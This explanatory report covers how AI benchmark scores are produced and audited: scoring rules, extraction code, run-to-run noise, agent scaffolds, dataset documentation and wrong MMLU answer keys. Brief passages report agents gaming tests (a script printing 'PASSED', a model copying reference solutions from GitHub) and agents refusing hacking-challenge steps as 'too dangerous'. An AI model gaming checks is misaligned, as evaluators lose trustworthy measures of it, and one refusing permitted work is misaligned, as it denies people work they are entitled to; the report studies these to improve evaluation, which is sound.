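# Reproducible and publicly auditable AI benchmarks: scoring rules, data documentation and black-box evaluators

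## How a benchmark score is made, and what it takes to reproduce or audit one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a procedure for turning a system's outputs into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and one striking result can change the field's direction. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the "deep learning revolution" to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network classified the images in the ImageNet benchmark far better than other algorithms did. Most scores are capability scores, which measure how well a model does a task. Some are explanation scores, which measure how well a written description of a component inside a model predicts what that component does.

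People outside research act on benchmark scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that adopters use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, counts procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for classifying general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). Few of these people can test a model themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose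 quality the buyer cannot assess directly, and the benchmark score as a proxy for it.

### One item, from the question to the average

A test of computer-security knowledge might include this item: "Which port does HTTPS use by default? (A) 22, (B) 80, (C) 443, (D) 8080." The answer key, the list of reference answers, gives C.

Benchmark developers have to decide what ability such an item should measure before they write it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls for a precise definition of that ability and a statement of what the test leaves out. The port question tests recall of a fact, and a thousand questions like it would still test recall, even under the title "cybersecurity". Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that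 in four of them more than 95% of the questions required knowledge rather than analysis. An outsider needs both the written definition and the items to detect a mismatch between them.

For the item and its key, the useful records are the full text of both, who wrote them, what source they came from, and when anyone last checked them, since a correct answer in a field like security can go out of date. Sometimes most of the items are unavailable. SecBench, one of the eight benchmarks, reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released, and only 661 of those are in English.

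A harness, the software that runs the test, wraps each question in a prompt before sending it to the model. The prompt includes an instruction such as "answer with one letter", perhaps a few solved examples, and the formatting markers that a chat model expects. To reproduce or audit a score, an outsider needs the exact text the harness sent, not a paraphrase, because even small errors in it can matter. A stray placeholder in one benchmark's answer template derailed four of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested.

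The model then produces an output, which depends on settings such as the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words), the maximum length, and any stop sequence (a string at which the harness cuts the text off). NAAIMES also warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The record should therefore include the settings, the exact model version, the provider, the date and, most importantly, the raw output, word for word. Runnable code is a safer record of the settings than prose. For one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, the paper specified random sampling, but the released script in effect always took the most probable next word.

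Suppose the output reads: "A web server listens on port 443 for HTTPS, so the answer is C." The answer key holds a single letter, so a short program has to extract the letter from the output. One of the audited benchmarks uses a program that takes the first answer letter in the response. A crude version of that rule would pick up the opening "A" and mark the correct answer wrong. A reader would need both the extraction code and the stored output to discover this, because a description such as "we extracted the model's choice" would not reveal it.

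In the last two steps, the scoring rule gives each item a mark of 1 if the extracted letter matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the marks. The average depends on how the rule treats unreadable answers. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right and gives unreadable answers to another 100, it scores 70% when unreadable answers count as wrong and 77.8% when they are excluded. To check the score, an outsider needs the mark for every item and the rule for unreadable answers.

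Berriche and colleagues write the whole chain as a nest of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, P turns its items into prompts, I runs the model m on them, E extracts and marks the answers, and A aggregates the marks into the score S. Each function uses the output of the previous step, so an early mistake carries through to the score. The score therefore depends on both the model and the pipeline. In one audit, changing a single pipeline choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

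The notation also separates two ways of checking a score, re-scoring and re-generation. Anyone who has the stored outputs can re-score them by changing E or A and computing a new score, without running the model. Changing P or I requires re-generation, which means running the model again. Because the outputs stay the same, re-scoring isolates the effect of the changed step exactly, whereas re-generation measures the change only through the new outputs that result.

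### The same values, the same findings, the same conclusions

"Reproducible" has no settled meaning. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) sets out several competing sets of definitions, and even specialists get confused. When a journal of language research prepared an editorial to launch reproducibility as a topic, its writers had to submit a correction before publication because they had decided that two of the central definitions should be swapped.

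*Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) proposes the scheme most useful for benchmarks. It distinguishes three things that a second study might reproduce. A value is a number, such as a score of 70.0%. A finding is a relation between values, such as model X scoring higher than model Y. A conclusion is a broader statement drawn from findings, such as that X knows more about computer security. A score is reproducible at one of these levels if someone else can follow the published procedure and arrive at the same value, finding or conclusion.

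Exact values are the hardest to reproduce. Even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, outputs can vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Older work with simpler systems had the same problem. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites an analysis of 34 reproduction studies in language processing, in which only about 14% of the values were reproduced exactly. Cohen and colleagues could not reproduce even their own values, as two of their papers reported average frequencies of negation that differed by roughly a factor of two on the same collection of texts.

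A ranking can hold even when scores vary between runs. If X scores 70.0% in one run and 69.6% in the next while Y stays near 60%, X still ranks first. But rankings can also change. When Berriche and colleagues ran their ten models through one standardized harness, nine moved by three or more places on at least one benchmark. Even when two researchers agree on every number, they can disagree about what the numbers mean. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) argues that a score is evidence only for the response it records, and that a deployment decision may depend on something else, such as robustness.

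The level that matters depends on how the score is used. A buyer choosing between two models needs the finding, while a regulator with a pass mark of 80% needs the value, or at least a range that reflects its uncertainty.

### Repeating a score and checking it

A score is auditable if an outsider can inspect how it was produced and test whether each step is correct. A score can be auditable without being reproducible, and vice versa.

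In the earlier port question, anyone who runs the faulty extraction program on the stored sentence will get a zero every time, so the score is reproducible but wrong. Something similar happened on a real benchmark when a length limit below the host's minimum made every request to GPT-5.4 fail. The harness graded the error messages, giving a score of 0.3%, and repeating the run under the same limit would have produced the same score. Even when the pipeline has no such errors, a benchmark can be reproducible and consistent but fail to measure the real-world ability named in its title.

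*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study in which language models described the structure of prompts. By August 17, 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available to query, so nobody could repeat it in full. The audit used the stored records instead. Of seven claims and assumptions, one remained strongly supported, and detecting the failures required no new data.

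Reproducing or auditing a benchmark score requires the output and mark for each item, the code version and the settings. These are easy to publish, but hardly anyone publishes them all. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claim a compressed model performs equivalently to another. Not one had released per-item results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders can't check even the arithmetic. For a benchmark of a few thousand items, those results would take up only a few megabytes.

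Public results often lack the information needed to repeat a run as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the maximum length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures come from harvested records, so a setting reported only in an appendix may count as missing. Closer reading finds more disclosure, but still large gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot, scored papers on benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) at an average of 0.38 out of 1 for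 disclosure, against 0.66 for classical benchmarks. None of the agent papers fully specified its harness.

### When part of the scoring is itself a model

Unlike the port question, which has one right letter, a request for a summary or advice has countless acceptable answers, and no string comparison will recognise them all. For these tasks, benchmark makers use a learned evaluator, a trained model whose output is part of the score. It may be a classifier that rates text for toxicity, or a judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. Multiple-choice tests can also use learned evaluators. The standardized harness in the cybersecurity audit uses a language model to extract and judge answers, with the model's version, prompt and temperature fixed.

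Carro and colleagues distinguish an annotator, who labels the test data beforehand, from an evaluator, who assesses the outputs afterwards. A model can fill either role. If it only helped write the answer key, anyone can still read and correct the key. But a model used as an evaluator makes a fresh judgement on each output, so outsiders can't inspect those judgements in advance.

A learned evaluator is a black box when its weights (the numbers produced by training) or its training data are secret, or when users cannot keep its version fixed. Without the weights, outsiders cannot run a copy or inspect how it works internally. Without the training data, they cannot check whether the evaluator was trained on the test's answers. If it runs on a provider's servers, the provider can change or withdraw it. A model with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data is a black box only because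 outsiders cannot check what it was trained on.

Records help even when an AI model does the grading. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the grader's input, its rubric (the written grading criteria) and its decision beside each submission. NAAIMES want evaluators to check AI judges against human graders on a representative sample. An outsider can use such a log to dispute a particular mark, but predicting the next one is still hard, whereas it would be easy if the grader were a twenty-line extraction program.

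### The case for publishing, and the main objection

Eriksson and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be subject to the same demands for transparency as the models they test. The case for this rests on four claims, all of which can be tested against evidence.

1. *Errors get found.* Cohen and colleagues put all the data and code for one of their studies online and had two trainees repeat it; one of them found a bug in the analysis. Stored logs can do similar work inside an organisation. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, looked into unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous", which a pass-or-fail mark records as inability.
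2. *Scores become comparable.* Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 51.9% of them the scores diverged by more than a 5% threshold. Published settings would let a reader see which of those comparisons were fair.
3. *Disagreements can be traced to a cause.* With the outputs and the code in hand, two parties can swap one step at a time until their numbers meet.
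4. *Those affected can contest a result.* That group is wide. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) counts operators, regulators, journalists and the people who write and label test items among those with a stake in evaluations. This claim asks the most, since a person with a grievance needs the records, the skill to read them, and somebody obliged to answer.

One argument against publishing everything is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Anything put online may end up in the next model's training data, and a model trained on the port question and its key can answer C from memory. Keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk, as NAAIMES acknowledges. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a US government testing programme withholds its test data from models in advance for this reason. The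 risk is greatest when the items and the key are published. Harness code, settings and averaging rules reveal few answers. Raw outputs fall in between, because a model's reply often repeats the question.

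## Scoring rules: how the same answers earn different scores

Publishing scoring code reveals few of a test's answers, and it is important because two careful researchers can apply different but sensible rules to identical outputs and get very different scores. Many of these rules use no trained model and are short programs that anyone with the code can follow line by line.

### Four ways to mark an answer

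The simplest rule is exact match, which gives a mark of 1 if the output and the answer key are exactly the same text. If the key is C, the output "C" earns the mark, but "C, because HTTPS uses port 443" does not. Two people who apply exact match will always agree, but the rule also tests whether the model follows formatting instructions. Prefix match is looser and only requires the output to begin with the key, so the longer answer would earn the mark.

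Pattern-based extraction searches the output for something that looks like an answer and compares it with the key. A strict pattern might accept only "ANSWER: C". Berriche and colleagues print a more lenient extractor in their cybersecurity audit. It looks first for a line such as "Answer: C", then a line containing only a letter, then a line that starts with one, and finally any standalone letter from A to D. Each step catches answers that the previous one missed, but is more likely to pick up a letter that isn't an answer. Only because the code is public can readers see that, taken literally, it could read a line starting with "Because" as the answer B.

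For multiple-choice questions, a harness can compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters instead of scoring a written answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Suppose that after the port question it gives 0.50 to "The", 0.30 to "C", 0.10 to "A", 0.05 to "B" and 0.02 to "D". If the harness compares only the four letters, C has the highest probability and the model earns the mark. If the model has to write its most probable answer, it starts with "The", and exact match scores it zero.

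Some harnesses compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. For an option with n tokens, the calculation is:

log P(option) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A harness can score each answer option by adding the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. These logarithms are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the sum, and long options tend to lose. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2 and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The sums are −1.6 and −2.0, so the short option wins. If the harness divides each sum by the number of tokens, the long option wins, with −0.5 against −1.6. Outsiders often can't apply either method to a commercial model, because many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

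A programming task can be solved correctly in many ways, so benchmarks usually score code by running unit tests, small programs that check whether it behaves as required. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for 642 tasks taken from real software projects. An AI agent receives a written instruction and a copy of the project from before the fix. When the agent finishes, the harness saves the agent's edits as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, adds hidden tests and runs them. A parser then reads the results from the log. Two lists name the tests that count: those that failed before the fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass.

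The fresh copy matters because the benchmark's original harness ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used. A scripted agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The parser matters too because it is an extraction rule. One of the original parsers assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. As a basic check on the repaired rule, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. This check can't rule out tests that wrongly reject other correct solutions.

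### What to divide by, and how to average

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty outputs are correct and in the required format, 12 are correct but phrased freely, 8 give no answer, and 20 are in the required format but wrong.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict extraction, all outputs counted | 60/100 | 60% |
| Lenient extraction, all outputs counted | 72/100 | 72% |
| Strict extraction, unparsed outputs dropped | 60/80 | 75% |
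| Lenient extraction, non-answers dropped | 72/92 | 78% |

The score rises by 18 points from the first row to the last, although the outputs are the same in every row. The ranking can change too. A second model that always uses the required format and gets 70 questions right scores 70% under all four rules. It beats the first model under the first rule and loses to it under the other three.

The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. Strict extraction makes sense if another program will read the answers, since it couldn't use a badly formatted one. Lenient extraction is fairer for a test of knowledge. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight of their benchmarks and found that none includes formatting in the ability it measures. Leaving missing answers out of the score is harder to defend, because a model can then raise its score by not answering hard questions.

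Scores also depend on how results are averaged. If a model scores 90% on a task with 900 items and 50% on a task with 100, averaging over items gives 86%, while averaging the two task scores gives 70%. Partial credit also affects scores. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, has 927 questions with several correct options and gives no credit to a model that names only one of them. The eight models with readable outputs named only one correct option on 10% to 33% of those questions.

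Even the direction of the scale can differ. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, 100 × max(0, 1 − error/7.7), so higher is better. The number 7.7 appears in a configuration file but not in the AthenaBench paper, so readers can't recompute the score from the paper alone.

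When a model attempts each task several times, its score also depends on how the attempts are combined. If it succeeds in c of m attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one success is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. The chance that all k succeed is C(c, k)/C(m, k). A task solved in three of ten attempts therefore scores 0.30 for a single attempt, 0.92 for at least one success in five, and 0 for five successes in five. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, computed all three scores for a coding model called DeepSWE-preview from one set of results and got 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%, respectively.

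### Three versions of one test

In 2023, a dispute over MMLU made the problem widely known. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in the scoring code. Meta had adapted code from the test's creators at UC Berkeley, while the leaderboard used evaluation software from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Stanford's HELM project had a third version.

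All three used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate an answer and checked it against the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "C. via hexokinase". The prompts also differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

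| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under EleutherAI's version, and Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. The weakest models gained, with GPT-NeoX-20B rising from about the level of random guessing under the Berkeley and HELM versions to 33% under EleutherAI's. The prompts changed along with the scoring rule, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. The Berkeley and HELM scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models tested, so the choice between comparing letters and generating one mattered little here.

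EleutherAI's harness later adopted an implementation that matched the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. But in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting. In response, it ran models with standardized prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction, which allows others to re-score the answers.

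### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues tested scoring choices more systematically. It covered 23 tasks, 48,662 questions and ten models: two commercial models, four general models with downloadable weights, and four specialized for cybersecurity. For each benchmark, the researchers reconstructed both the pipeline described in the documentation and the one the released code runs, and noted where they differed. Where possible, they then changed one setting at a time. They identified 15 kinds of failure and found at least two in every benchmark.

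Some of these tests re-scored stored outputs, and others required new ones. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Change | Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Same outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping unreadable answers | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench task | 0.2% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Prefix match instead of exact match | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Credit for related answers | Qwen3.6, CTI-Bench task | 32.0% | 62.0% | Yes |
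| Removing a stop sequence | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | 85.9% | No |
| Raising the output limit | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% | No |
| Random sampling instead of the most probable token | Primus-Merged, CyberMetric | 17.2% | 57.2% | No |
| Comparing probabilities instead of generated text | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% | No |

Gemma-4's 100% came from two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then kept writing, which exact match rejects and prefix match accepts. Qwen3.6 scored zero because the harness stopped it at the first line break, while it was still reasoning. No single fix helps every model. Comparing probabilities raised Gemma-4's score by 41 points but cut Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

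These are extreme cases, and the typical effect was often much smaller. Among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule on RedSage-Bench, the median gap was 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 scored between 90.2% and 90.7% under all three of the benchmark's rules. The largest losses were mostly among models that ignored the required format, so extraction rules matter less to a buyer comparing two leading models than to one considering a small specialized model. The results come from one field, and the researchers didn't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs.

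The effect on rankings was broader. Berriche and colleagues compared each benchmark's original ranking with the one from their standardized harness, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.47 for the computer-security part of MMLU, 0.03 for SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 for the other six benchmarks. On the MMLU questions, Gemma-4 rose six places and the specialized model Primus-Nemotron fell seven. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain these moves, even though that test has only 100 questions. Across all the benchmarks, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 random resamples of the questions.

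The standardized harness changed the prompts and settings as well as the scoring, and it used a language model as judge. When the researchers separated these effects, generating new outputs changed the model rankings more than changing the extraction method did on five of the eight benchmarks. Stored outputs can be rescored to correct a bad extraction rule, but they can't recover an answer that a bad prompt or limit prevented the model from giving.

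### Why a second run gives different outputs

Re-scoring stored outputs with the same code should give the same score to the last digit, but re-generation has no such guarantee.

One reason is sampling. At any temperature above zero, a different early token can lead to a different answer.

At temperature zero the model always produces its most probable token, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs because computers round the results of arithmetic. Rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two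 answers diverged from that point.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). With the common 16-bit format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a 500-problem test. Calculating in 32 bits reduced these standard deviations to zero and 0.12 points respectively, but it needs more memory and computing time.

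Users of a hosted model can't control the batch, since the server may combine their request with other people's. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server's results can be repeatable for any given batch and still differ when the batch changes. In a small demonstration reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B was given the same prompt at temperature zero, alone and in a batch of eight, and the two answers differed from the 58th token onward. The answers from three larger batches matched the one produced alone, so the test shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

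A provider may also point the same model name at a new version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences in context length, safety filters and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory) among providers that host the same open model. In these cases, a second run may test a different system.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of sampling and numerical noise on coding agents' scores. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, and one combination still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Temperature also affected average scores. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended setting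 and 20.4% at zero. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise.

### The agent's software and its machine

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns their results and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the same model scored 51.4% with a third scaffold. The center also found that the smallest GPT-5.4 model rose from 37.4% to 52.1% when it used OpenAI's scaffold instead of a plain terminal.

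The scaffold may not explain all of these gaps, because most such comparisons rest on single runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three scaffolds and compared the differences with those between unchanged reruns. No scaffold was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

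There were exceptions, though. A scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the output limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them, so a scaffold's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Liu and Han also cite a study in which a single scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

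It may be a poor guide across benchmarks as well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Estimated agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide uncertainty around both.

Access to the internet can matter more than the scaffold's design. While preparing their new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

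Scores also depend on the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at six levels of memory and processing power. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended resources and stopped any task that exceeded them. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail at that setting, against 0.5% with no limit, and the overall score was 6 points lower. Up to about three times the recommended level, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and score changes stayed within noise. Beyond that, they made the test easier by letting the agent use heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism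 about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Few papers give enough detail for a reader to check any of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, from May 2026, graded eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older static ones, using the papers and their public code repositories. It scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields: the benchmark's identity and version, the harness (agent benchmarks only), the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures.

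| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | n/a |
| Settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

By the paper's own figures, the agent mean would fall to 0.36 without the harness field, so the field raises the average, although the paper suggests that it lowers it. The gap comes from missing costs, missing failure counts and incomplete version details. All the zeros were for information the papers left out, not for false statements.

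These grades are rough, and another grader could easily change several figures. One person assigned them in a single pass, and two papers' grades rest on an abstract and a repository page because the full text failed to load. Some grades also look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers disclosed similar details about their settings, and both omitted the random seed, the software that ran the open models and the date, yet SWE-bench received 0.5 and AgentBench 1.

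The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues supports the general finding in more detail. They checked nine settings in each of eight benchmarks and could not recover 44 of the 72 values from the documentation alone. The documentation omitted 36 of these values. For the other eight, either the documentation conflicted with the released code or the code conflicted with itself.

### What to release

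Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, uses its version numbers to show how a change affects old results. Developers must rerun their models when the first number changes, but only need to regrade stored results when the second changes, and can reuse their scores when the third changes.

To re-score a result, they need:

- the raw output for every item, including blanks and error messages, or the final patch and test log for a coding agent
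- the answer key or hidden tests, with a version number
- the extraction and marking code that produced the score, including any test-log parser
- the rules for missing answers, unreadable answers and partial credit
- the mark for every item, the averaging method and any constants it uses

To run the model again, they also need:

- the full text of every item and the exact prompt, including system instructions, solved examples and chat formatting
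- the exact model version, the provider and the date of the run
- the temperature, output limit, stop sequences, random seed and number of attempts per item
- for a downloadable model, the serving software, numerical precision, processor type and count, and batch size
- for an agent, the scaffold and its version, the tools, the step and time limits, the network rules, and both the guaranteed and maximum computing resources
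- for an agent's software environment, a digest (a fingerprint calculated from its contents), since a developer can later attach the same name to different contents

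## Test data: what documentation records and what outside audits have found

Good scoring code still produces a wrong score if the answer key is wrong. To judge how likely that is, an outsider needs to know where the items came from, how the developers chose them and who checked the answers. Documentation can supply all of this, but people found most of the serious faults in popular benchmarks only by working through the items.

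### What the documentation should record

| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Source of each item | Whether the text was online before developers trained the model |
| Method of selection | Whether the developers kept items because certain models failed them |
| Who wrote and checked the answers | Whether the checkers knew the subject, how many saw each item, and how often they agreed |
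| Known errors | Whether a score includes items that someone has already shown to be faulty |
| Licence | Whether an outsider may copy the items and publish a corrected set |
| Version | Whether two scores come from the same items and the same key |
| Intended use | Whether a claim goes beyond what the developers designed the test to measure |

These entries can help an auditor find likely errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes extra multiple-choice options that language models wrote and that were intended to be wrong. Some turned out to be correct, which left questions with more than one right answer. An auditor who knows that a model wrote these options can check them first.

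In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting datasets with datasheets, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of operating limits and recommended uses. Dataset creators answer questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Programs can't easily check the answers because they are written in prose.

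Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts much of the same information into structured fields. A Croissant file lists the dataset's creators, licence and version, describes its columns, and can include a digest for each file. A program can then detect that a file has changed or that the licence is missing, but not that an answer in the dataset is wrong.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring Croissant files for new datasets in its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025. Its general checklist for authors, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), is less strict. Authors are asked whether their paper gives open access to its data and code, and they may answer no. Reviewers can't reject a paper merely for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution. The checklist's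 example of this exception is a new open-source benchmark.

*BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure how well benchmark developers follow good practice. It graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering every stage from design to retirement. Quality varied widely, and most of the developers neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. Later surveys, including the ones on missing settings described earlier, found similar gaps in reporting. Other researchers have since measured how many of the answers in the test data are wrong, which a documentation checklist can't show.

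### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) notes that checking every question in a benchmark of that size by hand is prohibitively expensive. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had people re-annotate a sample, MMLU-Redux, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Among the sampled virology questions, more than 57% had errors; 30% had a wrong answer key and another 15% were unclear. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched the re-annotated labels to 5,984 questions and found a similar share, 6.25%, with a flagged error.

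In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published the results of a search for incorrect MMLU answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

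The researchers could settle 63 of these 69 questions, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts preferred an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new.

One disputed question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists "both fall" as correct. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Their answer is right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

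The search would also have missed 51 (60%) of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the 5,406 questions, because the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. Adding the 29 new errors to those 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 98% under the original key.

### When models agree against the key

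A vote among models should not be enough to change an answer key, because different models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the readable answers chose the same option, which was not the key's. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the pairing of items lowered that rate to 26% or 27%, so the overlap isn't due to chance. The audit treats the 134 questions as candidates for human review.

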